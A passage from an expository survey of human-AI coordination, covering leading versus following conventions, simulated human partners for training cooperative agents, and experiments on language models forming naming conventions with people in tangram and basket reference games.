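Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot on this idea in the mid-2010s. A person and a robot had to carry a table through a doorway and could turn it in either direction, but one direction gave the robot a better view of the door. The researchers assumed that a person remembers the last few steps and, when the robot's behaviour conflicts with their own, switches to the robot's way with some probability, which they called adaptability. The robot inferred this probability from how the person responded. It guided adaptable people towards the better direction and went along with the rest. In experiments with people, teams did better with this robot than with one that only adapted to the person, and people continued to trust it.

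Whether to insist depends on how much time is left as well as on adaptability. Suppose the agent knows that a person follows a convention worth 0.6 per round, and a better one is worth 1. The agent can play the better one for two rounds. The first round fails for certain, after which the person switches with probability $a$. If the second round also fails, the agent goes back to the person's convention. Over $T$ rounds, the attempt is worthwhile when

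$$a\,(T-1) + 0.6\,(1-a)(T-2) > 0.6\,T$$

With ten rounds left, $a$ has to be above 0.29. With four left, it has to be above 0.67, so the agent should usually follow.

### Learning when to lead

Most population-trained agents learn only to follow, identifying their partner's convention and adopting it. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue that such an agent will adopt even a poor convention, because it has never trained with a partner who could have switched to a better one. Real partners often know several ways of working but not all of them. Most chefs can chop and sauté, for example, but only some can use a specialised tool.

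ConventionPlay trains an agent for such partners in three steps:

1. Train many agents in self-play, pair them all with one another, and group those that score similarly with the same partners. Each group counts as a convention.
2. Train a set of adaptable partners. Each one is a best response to agents from a random selection of conventions, always at least two but never all of them, so it has a limited repertoire.
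3. Train the final agent, which has memory, as a best response to the fixed and adaptable partners together.

The agent learns both to lead and to give up leading because some of its training partners will follow it to a higher reward and others won't. It gets no bonus for influencing anyone.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three games. In the matching game, two players choose among eight actions for 20 rounds and see only their partner's last three choices. In the rendezvous game, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the assembly game, they build an object together by one of five methods, each requiring its own tools. The test partners were of three kinds: fixed ones, trained ones with limited repertoires, and scripted ones that followed the agent only if its choice was in their repertoire. The table shows the percentage of the reward possible with each partner that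 the agents earned when every convention had a different value:

| Game | Agent | Fixed partners | Trained adaptable partners | Scripted adaptable partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fictitious Co-Play | 95 | 39 | 49 |
| Matching | ConventionPlay | 86 | 81 | 51 |
| Rendezvous | Fictitious Co-Play | 87 | 75 | 63 |
| Rendezvous | ConventionPlay | 97 | 91 | 78 |
| Assembly | Fictitious Co-Play | 53 | 18 | 28 |
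| Assembly | ConventionPlay | 63 | 67 | 68 |

With trained adaptable partners in the matching game, MEP did better than Fictitious Co-Play, reaching 64%, but this was still well below ConventionPlay's 81%.

The agent loses some reward by probing partners who never adapt. When a partner in the matching game stuck to the least valuable action, most other agents gave in within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay tried alternatives for three to six. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss from probing fixed partners at 0 to 5% of the highest reward in the game, but it was 9 points in the matching game when measured against the best reward possible with each partner. The loss is proportionately larger with a partner whose only convention is a poor one, and the agent can't tell at first that this partner will never move. When partners could adapt for a limited number of rounds before freezing,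 ConventionPlay's advantage grew with the number of rounds.

Leading can help even when no convention is better than another. With equal rewards in the matching game, Fictitious Co-Play earned 95% of the possible reward with fixed partners but only 67% with trained adaptable ones, while ConventionPlay earned 94% and 87%. Two followers who keep reacting to each other would produce a drop like Fictitious Co-Play's. In the assembly game, two followers can also get stuck waiting for each other to commit to a method. In the equal-reward version of that game, another agent, trained with partners that could adapt to every convention, earned 89% with fixed partners but 9% with trained adaptable ones.

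All of these partners were programs, and nobody has yet tested ConventionPlay with people. The researchers also gave the method the number of conventions to look for, which a designer may not know in a real kitchen. Each test partner had a fixed repertoire, but a person can learn new conventions during the task. People may also see a probe as a mistake or as stubbornness, and trust the agent less. The table-carrying experiments suggest that a robot can insist for a while without losing people's trust, but that robot had only one alternative to propose. An agent that tries several in a row might exhaust a person's patience before it finds one they know.

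## Building simulated human partners

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice games than people can supply. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, trained each of their Overcooked policies for 100 million steps, or 250,000 games of 400 steps. At a minute per game, one volunteer would have to play non-stop for almost six months. Designers therefore train agents with human proxies, programs that stand in for people. Self-play populations can serve as proxies, but nothing ties them to human behaviour. The main alternatives need different amounts of human data and theory:

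| Simulated partner | Human data | What the designer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of recorded play | Recorded games | Very little |
| Partner with a hidden preference | None | Which events people care about |
| Planner that stays close to human play | Many recorded games | People plan ahead, imperfectly |
| Partner from a generative model | Optional | New people resemble blends of the recorded players |
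| Cognitive model | Enough to set a few parameters | How people choose, remember and learn |

### Copying recorded play

The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what a person would do in each situation. Carroll and colleagues introduced it to Overcooked in 2019. They recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, split the recordings in two and trained a clone on each half. They used one clone as a training partner and the other as a test partner. In a study with 60 people, an agent trained with the clone scored higher than a self-play agent (p = 0.01) and an agent from a population that learned together (p < 0.01). In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent kept colliding with people until they gave way, while the clone-trained agent tended to take onions by whichever route the person had chosen.

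Researchers have used these clones for years. *BCR-DRL* (2024) reuses them in three kitchens where they play about as well as an average person. But they have three weaknesses that more training would not fix.

First, a single clone of many people behaves like their average. If the data are plentiful, the network converges on

$$\pi_{\text{clone}}(a \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\, \pi_k(a \mid s)$$

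where $\pi_k$ is person $k$'s policy and $P(k \mid s)$ is that person's share of the recordings of situation $s$. Suppose half the people always go clockwise around the ring and half always go anticlockwise. A clone without memory chooses afresh on every lap, so it goes the same way on four laps in a row only one time in eight. Every real person does so every time.

Second, the clone has no examples to follow in situations that nobody recorded. If it had a 0.5% chance per step of entering one and never recovered, it would finish only 13% of 400-step games without trouble. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the researchers made them take a random action after three steps in the same place. The clones still scored much lower than people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the agents trained with them also did worse.

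Third, the clones don't adapt. In Cramped Room, people learned that the self-play agent always delivered soup by the same route, so they kept out of its way. A clone without memory would never learn this, and one with memory could in principle, but it would need recordings of people adapting to an agent much like the agent being trained.

### Giving partners unusual preferences

Yu and colleagues address a different gap: people don't always want what the game rewards. In their Distant Tomato kitchen, onion soup takes less walking than tomato soup, so every partner in a Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent trained with this population ruined it by adding onions.

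Their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives each simulated partner a private reward:

$$R_w(s, a_1, a_2) = w^\top \phi(s, a_1, a_2)$$

Here $\phi$ counts events such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and $w$ contains a weight for each event, which may be negative. The method has three steps:

1. Draw many sets of weights at random. For each set, train a partner that maximises the private reward alongside one that maximises the ordinary reward.
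2. Keep the biased partners whose event counts differ most from one another.
3. Add an equal number of MEP partners, then train the final agent to earn the ordinary reward with all of them.

The agent scored 278 with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, while the agents trained on three other populations scored 23 or less. The method generates partners with this kind of preference, so the results with 60 volunteers matter more. In Distant Tomato, the agent correctly added a tomato to a half-filled pot 1.4 times per game, and the others never did. In a kitchen with three pots, it scored 383 with people, compared with 324 for the next best agent.

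Testing only with cloned humans would have hidden part of the new agent's advantage. In Counter Circuit, the new agent and the MEP agent scored about the same with a clone (107 and 110), but the new agent did significantly better with people. Yu and colleagues found that the clones' movements covered only a narrow part of the range of people's movements.

They also prove that some hidden reward can account for any policy that doesn't adapt. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because any behaviour is optimal for a partner whose private reward is always zero. The proof doesn't show that a weighted list of kitchen events, which the designer has to write, can describe real people. Random weights also carry no information about how common each preference is.

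### Keeping a planner close to human play

Clones tend to play worse than the people they copy, especially in games that reward planning. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, fixed this by letting the clone look ahead. A search estimates the value $Q(a)$ of each action, and the simulated player then chooses with probability

$$P(a) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\, \exp\{Q(a)/\lambda\}$$

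The parameter $\lambda$ sets how closely the simulated player sticks to human habits. Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, but B is worth one point more. At $\lambda = 10$, the simulated player chooses B 11% of the time. This rises to 23% at $\lambda = 1$ and 94% at $\lambda = 0.2$. Varying $\lambda$ therefore produces players with different skill levels, all with recognisably human habits.

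In chess and Go, adding a moderate amount of search to a clone of human players made it both stronger and more human-like. Search can improve the clone's predictions because people plan too. A clone of strong amateur chess players predicted 53.2% of moves by players at that level on its own and 54.3% with search. At some settings, the version with search also beat the plain clone in more than 90% of games.

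Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, used this to build training partners for Hanabi. Their plain clone averaged 19.7 points in self-play, and the improved version averaged between 21.8 and 22.7, depending on $\lambda$. They then trained an agent as a best response to the improved partners, but made it, too, favour actions that people take:

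$$a^* = \arg\max_a \,[\,Q(a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,]$$

Without the second term, the agent could discover a strange hint that happens to make its simulated partner play slightly better but would confuse a person. During play, the agent also searches a few moves ahead to avoid disasters in unfamiliar positions. It did better than human experts when both were paired with strangers of mixed skill. It also did better than a plain best response to a clone when experts played repeatedly with each of the two agents.

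The method needs a large collection of human games and a fast simulator for the search. Its partners also inherit the conventions of the community that supplied the games, because $\lambda$ changes how well a partner plays but not which conventions it starts from.

### Generating partners and searching for difficult ones

A generative model can produce a different partner for every game. In GAMMA, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a network to compress the record of a game into a short code $z$. A second network, the decoder, predicts a player's next action from that code and the play so far:

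$$p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{0..t-1})$$

Each new $z$ gives a new partner, which may combine the habits of several recorded players. The designer can train the same model on recordings of both people and simulated agents. The distribution from which the designer draws $z$ is the agent's prior over partners. If human recordings are scarce, the designer can supplement them with recordings of simulated agents and draw most values of $z$ from the region where the human games lie.

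Adding generated partners generally raised scores in a study with 80 people. But in the Multi-Strategy Counter kitchen, where soups can use onions or tomatoes, the lead over an agent trained on a cloned human was not significant. Scores with a cloned human were again a misleading guide to scores with people.

Most randomly drawn partners soon become easy for the agent. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, therefore add an adversary that chooses the codes. Their method, GOAT, rewards the adversary for finding a partner $\pi_P$ that plays well with its own copy but badly with the agent $\pi_C$:

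$$\text{regret} = J(\pi_P, \pi_P) - J(\pi_P, \pi_C)$$

The decoder stays frozen, so the adversary can choose from the partners the decoder already produces but can't train it to sabotage games. When the adversary was instead rewarded only for low scores, it chose partners that did things like standing in a corner.

Forty people played with GOAT and five other agents. GOAT did not differ significantly from GAMMA in Counter Circuit, but it scored 38% higher than the previous best method in Multi-Strategy Counter. GOAT achieved this gain without human data because the generator had learned only from simulated agents.

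This definition of regret overlooks some partners that an agent should practise helping. Two chefs who only fetch onions deliver no soup, so such a partner has a self-play score of zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. Yet a person who only fetches onions is easy to help. Comparing the agent with a best response trained for each partner, instead of with the partner's self-play score, would solve this but would require much more computation.

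### Partners built from theories of behaviour

Cognitive models derive behaviour from a few assumptions about how people think, so they can respond sensibly in situations that nobody has recorded. Four kinds of assumption are relevant to coordination:

- **Noisy choice.** People usually pick better options but sometimes pick worse ones. The formula for human-regularised search becomes the standard model of this if the clone treats all actions as equally likely.
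- **Limited depth of reasoning.** Some people ignore what their partner is thinking, and others think only one or two steps further, as in cognitive hierarchy theory.
- **Instance-based memory.** People judge an option by recalling how similar choices turned out. Recent and frequent experiences come to mind most easily.
- **Hierarchical convention learning.** People learn about a partner and a community at the same time, as in CHAI.

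Very few agents have trained with partners built this way. In *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2023) gave agents an instance-based memory and had them learn to carry objects together. But these agents learned with one another and did not stand in for people while a different agent trained.

A simulator based on CHAI would be a natural next step. For a convention with two options, A and B, it could work like this:

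1. Draw a community by choosing the share of its members who use A.
2. Draw a person, and let them meet a few members of that community. If they have met $n_A$ people who use A and $n_B$ who use B, they expect a stranger to use A with probability $m = (1+n_A)/(2+n_A+n_B)$.
3. Let the person play with the agent. After each round, their expectation that the agent will choose A becomes

$$p = \frac{c\,m + \sum_{\tau} \beta^{\tau} x_{\tau}}{c + \sum_{\tau} \beta^{\tau}}$$

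   where $x_\tau$ is 1 if the agent chose A $\tau$ rounds before the latest one and 0 if it chose B, $c$ is the person's concentration, and $\beta$ is the decay that makes old evidence fade.

4. Let the person choose A with probability $p^\alpha / (p^\alpha + (1-p)^\alpha)$. A higher $\alpha$ makes the choice more consistent.
5. When the encounter ends, let the person add the agent to their count of acquaintances, then bring in the next person from the same community.

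Take a person who has met three users of A, so that $m = 0.8$, and set $c = 2$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 3$. If the agent keeps choosing B, the person responds like this:

| Times the agent has chosen B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's expectation of A | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Person's chance of choosing A | 98% | 60% | 28% | 15% |

With their next partner, this person starts from $m = 4/6$, or 0.67, which is most of the way back to their old expectation.

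The agent would train on thousands of communities and meet several simulated members of each in turn. It would score higher by applying what it learned from one member to the next, which ordinary population training never rewards. For a reference game, the designer would replace A and B with whole lexicons and use CHAI's speaker and listener equations, or an approximation of them.

The values of $c$, $\beta$ and $\alpha$ should vary from person to person and come from human data. Step 5 assumes that people treat an AI agent as one more member of their community. They may well keep separate expectations for AI agents, in which case the simulator needs a separate count.

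### Partners who adapt to the agent

When an agent trains with a partner that adapts, the two can develop conventions that work only between them if both networks keep learning throughout training. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of agents together on a version of Overcooked where the two players must settle on the same recipe. The agents succeeded every time with their own partners but 19% of the time with partners from other runs. Even agents that had settled on the same recipe often failed together.

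Their alternative, nested training, builds partners in levels:

- Level 0 consists of hand-written programs, each of which always makes one recipe.
- Level 1 agents train with the level 0 programs and learn to adapt to whichever recipe their partner is making. They stand in for adaptive people.
- The level 2 agent trains with a set of level 1 agents and is the one that meets real people.

The designer freezes each level before training the next. A frozen level 1 agent still adapts over a round of five games with the same partner, because its network has memory. But it starts each new round with the same habits, so the level 2 agent can't teach it a code over the course of training. The hand-written programs also have no private signals to pass to the levels above them.

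Biswas and colleagues prove that no private convention can emerge under these conditions. The proof assumes that some policy is a perfect partner for every agent on the level below, which is rarely true if the agent has to spend time working out who its partner is. The experiments are more persuasive. Across six network designs, agents trained with fixed partners succeeded with new adaptive partners 35% to 63% of the time, compared with 68% to 92% for the same designs with nested training. However, the test partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, which favours nested training.

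A language-model agent using GPT-6.1, with no training on the task, scored 89% when every partner could make every recipe. When each partner knew only some of the recipes, its score fell to 33%, while the nested agent scored 77%. The nested agent had learned to pick up one ingredient to see how its partner reacted.

In a study with 25 people, the nested agent completed 80% of its games, compared with 52% for PACE (p = 0.024). The nested agent's success rate rose over consecutive games with the same person, while PACE's stayed flat.

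The weak point is level 1, which Biswas and colleagues did not fit to human behaviour. Level 0 programs never give way, so the level 1 agents learned to wait and follow, and the level 2 agent learned to lead. It committed to a recipe first in 80% of games with simulated partners. A person who also likes to lead would be unfamiliar to this agent. The CHAI-based simulated people could replace level 1, because their learning rules stay fixed while the agent trains.

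### Checking a simulator before trusting it

A simulator can match people's average score and still be wrong about almost everything that matters for coordination. The designer should compare at least four patterns with human records:

| Pattern | What people do | How a simulator can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Differ consistently from one another | Every simulated person resembles the average |
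| Errors | Pause, slip and recover | Never hesitates, or gets stuck for good |
| Learning across rounds | In tangram games, use fewer words with each repetition | Stays the same, or learns everything at once |
| Change of partner | Go back to longer descriptions, but start shorter with each new partner | Carries on as before, or forgets everything |

To judge how closely a simulator should match human play, the designer can split the people in the data into two halves and measure how much the halves differ. A good simulator should differ from either half by about as much. The recordings should also include bad games. Carroll and colleagues discarded games in which two people scored less than one could have scored alone, so they trained their clones without examples of the worst coordination failures.

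A team's score can stay flat while the person on the team is learning. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that pairs of people in Overcooked improved from game to game, while teams of a person and a trained agent stayed at about the same level. But the people in the mixed teams took over a growing share of the deliveries. A tester who looked only at team scores would miss this change and wrongly conclude that a simulated partner who never learns is realistic.

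A simulated partner that matches recordings of two people playing together may still not match how people play with an agent. Carroll and colleagues suggest periodically collecting new games between people and the current agent, then retraining the simulated partner on them.

If the simulator is wrong, training will often find the error and make use of it. Recall the agent that can follow a person's convention for 0.6 points per round, or insist for two rounds on a better one worth 1. Suppose the simulated people switch after one failed round 60% of the time, but real people do so only 10% of the time. Over ten rounds, the agent averages:

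| | Follow | Insist for two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| With simulated people | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| With real people | 6.0 | 5.2 |

The agent learns during training to insist on its own convention, and its score in simulation seems to show an improvement. But with real people, it does worse than if it had followed theirs.

Testing the agent with a second simulator, built from different people's data, exposes some of these errors. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning agent one clone as its model of the partner, then paired the agent with a different clone. The agent and its partner got stuck in loops, although both clones came from the same pool of players. But a second simulator that shares the first one's assumptions will also share its mistakes, so the designer needs a small trial with people as well. In the example, insisting is worthwhile only if at least 29% of people switch after one failure.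 If only 2 of 20 people switched in a trial, the true rate would be unlikely to be that high, since a 29% rate would produce 2 or fewer switches only about 4% of the time.

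## Getting language models to form conventions with people

To coordinate with people as people do with each other, a language model must replace its long first descriptions with short names that suit its partner. Showing a person and a model the same pictures over several rounds tests this directly and most closely matches the experiments behind CHAI, the cognitive model of convention.

### Retraining during the game

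Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, built an early agent of this kind from an image-captioning network. The network's initial weights $\Theta$ capture how people in general describe photographs. After each trial, the agent takes six small training steps towards weights $\theta$ that suit the current partner. If the partner used utterance $u$ for picture $o$ from the set on display $C$, the steps increase

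$$\log P_\theta(u \mid o) + 0.1 \log P_\theta(o \mid u, C) - 0.5\, D_{\text{KL}}(P_\Theta \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

The first term makes the partner's wording more likely for that picture. The second teaches the agent that these words don't fit the other pictures on display. The third acts as a prior by penalising changes in how the network describes unrelated photographs. The agent also rehearses earlier trials so that the latest one doesn't dominate.

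In games with 57 people, the agent had to pick out which of four very similar photographs its partner was describing. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 93% over six repetitions, while a copy that did not adapt stayed just above chance on the same descriptions. So the improvement came at least partly from the agent adapting, and not only from people finding words that the original network understood.

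As a speaker, the agent shortened "a living room filled with lots of furniture" to "living room", but only because the researchers also trained the network on the noun phrases inside its description after each success. Without that step, success reinforced the whole description, so it never got shorter. As a theory of human speakers, simple reinforcement learning has the same problem.

Modern language models can read the record of a game without retraining. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) tested whether five models that accept images would use this record to shorten their messages. When prompted with only the rules of the game, none did. Three wrote longer messages as the game went on, and two mostly repeated themselves. When told to shorten their messages, the three stronger models did so but kept introducing new words, which gives a listener more to work out. They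 settled on short, stable names only when also told to reuse their earlier words. Hua and Artzi point out that communicating takes a model no effort, so it has no built-in incentive to say less.

### GPT-5 with people and with itself

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and mixed pairs. Each pair played 50 rounds with ten human-like tangrams, and each figure was the target once in every block of ten rounds. In each round, the describer sent one message, the other player chose a figure, and both then saw the target and the choice. The partners then swapped roles. GPT-5 received the same instructions as people, plus a required format for its answers. The final dataset included 109 people.

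| | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Overlap with the previous block's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice the human figure by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 by the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The GPT-5 pairs learned fastest, reaching 86% in the second block, but hardly shortened their messages. The mixed pairs also improved, but they ended below where the human pairs started.

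People and GPT-5 described the figures differently. In human pairs, 68% of descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater", and 12% were geometric, based on shapes and angles. In GPT-5 pairs, only 5% were pure analogies, and nearly all the rest were geometric or a mixture of the two. GPT-5 also seemed to make poor use of its human partners' choices. Describers repeated more of their wording after a success than after a failure, except when GPT-5 was describing to a person, where the difference was not significant.

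### Why a humanlike style wasn't enough

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its messages very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. They compared 39 mixed pairs that used this prompt with 39 that used the original prompt and with 32 human pairs.

The new prompt fixed the style of the descriptions in mixed pairs. They were no longer than those in human pairs, and 53% were analogies. GPT-5 also reused more of its wording after a success. But accuracy was only slightly higher than with the original prompt (p = 0.04), and the increase in shared wording was not significant. Human pairs still did much better on both measures. However, two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt achieved short, stable and accurate descriptions.

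Jones and colleagues conclude that partners must see the pictures in compatible ways before they can form conventions, and that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair rather than an individual. In CHAI's terms, two copies of GPT-5 share a prior over what a description might mean, but a person and GPT-5 do not. If a person says "the ice skater" and the model sees no skater in any of the pictures, shortening the description to that phrase only removes other clues the model could have used.

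The researchers reached this explanation by elimination, because their experiments did not measure how GPT-5 saw the figures. They also refined the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5, so a prompt developed with people might have worked better. Even so, independent evidence supports their explanation. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) gave four open-weight models transcripts of people describing twelve tangrams. Without any history, the models were only slightly above chance, whereas people new to the game did fairly well from the start. With the history of the same game and the correct answers, the models reached about 80% accuracy. Their accuracy was low again when earlier descriptions of the target figure were removed, so the models had learned particular names, not a general sense of how people see tangrams.

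The descriptions that were hard for the models also differed from those that were hard for people. When both saw the trials in their original order, the models' accuracy on individual trials correlated with people's at only 0.10 to 0.27, while the accuracy of two halves of the human group correlated at 0.42.

### Do pairs of models really form conventions?

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Jones and colleagues about pairs of models. In each of four rounds, two players had to put pictures of twelve baskets in order. The same player described the baskets every round, and the two could chat freely. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%. Accuracy for pairs of GPT-5.2 copies fell from 92% to 77%, and their descriptions stayed long. When GPT-5.2 described baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85%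 and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. When the person described baskets to GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower and did not improve.

Both studies found that models don't shorten their descriptions without explicit instructions, but one found that accuracy rises and the other that it falls. Members of both teams ran a joint experiment to find out why. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 each play the basket game with a copy of itself, for 40 sessions of five rounds. They prompted the models either to be concise but informative or to use one or two words in later rounds.

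The models stayed wordy with the gentler prompt, but the blunt one cut words per round by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. By the last round, GPT-5.5 used fewer than three content words per basket, down from about five, and was still 97.5% accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 92.5%, partly because a label such as "dark round basket" could fit several baskets. The prompts differed in other ways, including the required output format, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference.

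Prompting explains the difference in length but probably not the falling accuracy, because accuracy was high under both prompts this time. Memory is a more likely explanation. In the original basket study, the models kept the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures, so they had only the phrase "the scary rodent", whereas a person would also remember roughly what it looked like. Jones and colleagues kept earlier pictures in the record, and so did the joint experiment, which also marked which baskets the other player had placed correctly. The joint experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that memory was the cause.

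High agreement in wording is also weak evidence that two models have formed a convention. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with artificial pairs made by combining turns from two different games about the same figure. About 98% of turns contained vocabulary shared by both players, whether or not the two had interacted. Among people, real partners were far more likely to share vocabulary than artificial ones. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words, so some overlap was almost inevitable.

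The rise in accuracy from 56% to 99% in the Jones experiment is better evidence that the models formed conventions, because copies that only shared a vocabulary should have understood each other from the start. Some of that rise may be general practice with tangrams. A stricter test would be to swap partners late in the game and check whether accuracy falls.

### Training on success and cost

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to shorten its descriptions instead of instructing it to. They used Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open-weight model, and simulated games with four pictures and 20 trials:

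1. On each trial, the speaker model writes four descriptions of the target, and a listener model makes a guess from each.
2. The program finds the shortest description that led to a correct guess. It pairs this one with every description that was longer or that failed.
3. The program picks one of the four at random to add to the record, and the game continues.
4. After several hundred games, the researchers fine-tune the speaker to make the preferred description in each pair more likely than the other.

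This procedure does not reward the model for using fewer words than it did in the previous round. Early in a game, very short descriptions tend to fail, so the preferred description is longer. Later, the listener can connect a short name with the earlier description, so the short name becomes the preferred one.

A penalty on message length changes when a speaker should switch to a shorter name. Suppose a success is worth 1 point, and a 20-word description succeeds 95% of the time. Without a penalty for length, a two-word name is better only if it succeeds more than 95% of the time. If each word subtracts 0.01 points, the name is better once its chance of success passes 77%. The speaker should therefore start with the long description and switch when it has enough evidence that the name will work.

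With human listeners, the trained model's messages became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to this model than to the untrained models or one trained only on success. The success-only model was more accurate, but its messages with photographs grew 7% longer over the game. Training only to reduce message length produced short messages, but a simulated listener performed near chance with them.

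These results are more encouraging than those of Jones and colleagues, but the task was easier. It used four pictures instead of ten, and the model was always the speaker. People could only click on pictures, so they could not ask questions, suggest other names for the pictures or describe one for the model to find. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn a model's conventions, but it does not show whether the model can learn theirs.

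An alternative is to train models on human conversations. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned at length and then more briefly. They trained models to prefer the full form for the first mention and the brief form for later ones, so that the models would not use a short name before anyone had established it. Messages became up to 26% shorter in word-based reference games, though the listener was another model.

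People don't always settle on consistent wording either. Hua and colleagues set aside 35.5% of their human speakers because they kept changing their wording, which some thought the rules required. Vaduguru and colleagues found the same habit in 9 of 30 people describing photographs and 6 of 12 describing tangrams. An agent that expects every partner to settle on a name will misread some of them.

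### Cost, feedback and priors

A designer should give the model a reason to be brief, through training or an explicit prompt, but should let it shorten a description only after the partner has understood it. The training or prompt should also account for the listener's effort, because a four-word name that the partner already knows may be easier to understand than a new two-word one.

The model also needs a record that links each description to the picture, the partner's choice and the correct answer. The model should keep wording that worked and change wording that failed. Outside a game, it has to look for misunderstandings itself, because it can't rely on the person to point them out. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites earlier work in which people were less likely to repair a misunderstanding if they believed their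 partner was an AI.

Priors are the hardest part to fix with a prompt. The tangram speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained had an advantage because they had first tuned its vision on people's descriptions of other tangrams, which may partly explain why people could follow its names. When the person offers a name first, the model should usually adopt it, because that name already fits how the person sees the picture. GPT-4.1 tended not to do this in the puzzle task that Poelitz and colleagues designed. Zeng, Paige and colleagues report that people in that task took up the model's expressions more often than the model took up theirs.

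### From one person to the next

None of these experiments shows a model carrying conventions between people in the graded way that CHAI describes. The captioning network comes close in structure, with general weights $\Theta$ and partner-specific weights $\theta$. But it starts from the same $\Theta$ with each new person, which makes it a no-pooling model with a ready-made prior. Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues suggested adding a slower outer loop that moves $\Theta$ towards what the agent learned from each partner, but they did not build one.

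The models that Tan and colleagues tested were 30% to 50% accurate when given other groups' histories, which was better than with no history but far below the 80% they reached with the right group's history. The improvement over no history might come from partial transfer of names, or just from practice with the task. Tan and colleagues did not test whether a model's expectations shift gradually over a series of partners.

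The two easiest designs for a language model are to delete the record after each person, which gives no pooling, or to keep one long transcript without marking where the partner changed, which encourages complete pooling. A design between these extremes would keep a separate record for each person, along with a count of how many people used each name. If three of four people called a figure a skater and one called it a dancer, CHAI's counting rule for two meanings estimates a two in three chance that the next person will see a skater. The agent should use the word "skater" but keep the rest of the description until this person has understood the name.

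A designer could test this by having the model play with several people in turn, as in the networks of four. The lengths of its descriptions should follow the human pattern, and it should carry over only names that several earlier partners shared.

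## Moving from reference games to tasks with many steps

CHAI, the cognitive model of convention, describes people who name pictures. An agent that cooks, builds or plays cards must also work out what its partner expects, but four things change:

- **The hypotheses are policies.** A lexicon pairs words with objects, while a policy gives an action for every situation.
- **Feedback comes late.** In a tangram game, both players learn the result after each description. In a kitchen, a delivery comes after dozens of steps and doesn't show which of them helped.
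- **An action does something as well as communicating.** Putting an onion in a pot shows the partner which soup the cook has in mind, but it also fills a place in the pot.
- **A convention may apply only in some states.** Which way a chef goes around a ring matters only when another chef is in it.

The number of hypotheses grows quickly. Two words that can each mean either of two objects give $2^2 = 4$ lexicons. Ten states with four possible actions in each give $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ deterministic policies. If the action can also depend on the previous state, there are 100 situations and about $10^{60}$ policies. Each observation also covers less of what the agent needs to learn. Seeing what a partner does in one state rules out three quarters of the million policies, but the agent learns nothing about the other nine states unless it assumes that the partner's actions in different states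 are related.

Fortunately, nearly all of these policies perform very badly. If eight of the ten states have one good action each and the other two have two equally good actions, a competent partner can follow only four policies, the same as the number of lexicons.

### Separating the task from the partner

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, built a network around this idea. A task module $g^t$ looks at the state $s$ and produces a probability for each action, along with a summary $z$. Each partner $i$ has a separate module $g^p_i$, which turns $z$ into a second set of probabilities. The agent's policy with that partner is their product, rescaled to add up to 1:

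$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z_i}\, g^t(a \mid s)\; g^p_i(a \mid z)$$

If two levers are good, the task module might give each a probability of 0.5 and the other levers almost zero. If the partner module then weights the first lever nine times as heavily as the second, the agent pulls the first 90% of the time.

Nothing so far forces the modules to divide the work this way. The training therefore adds a penalty that pulls the task module towards the agent's average policy over its $n$ training partners:

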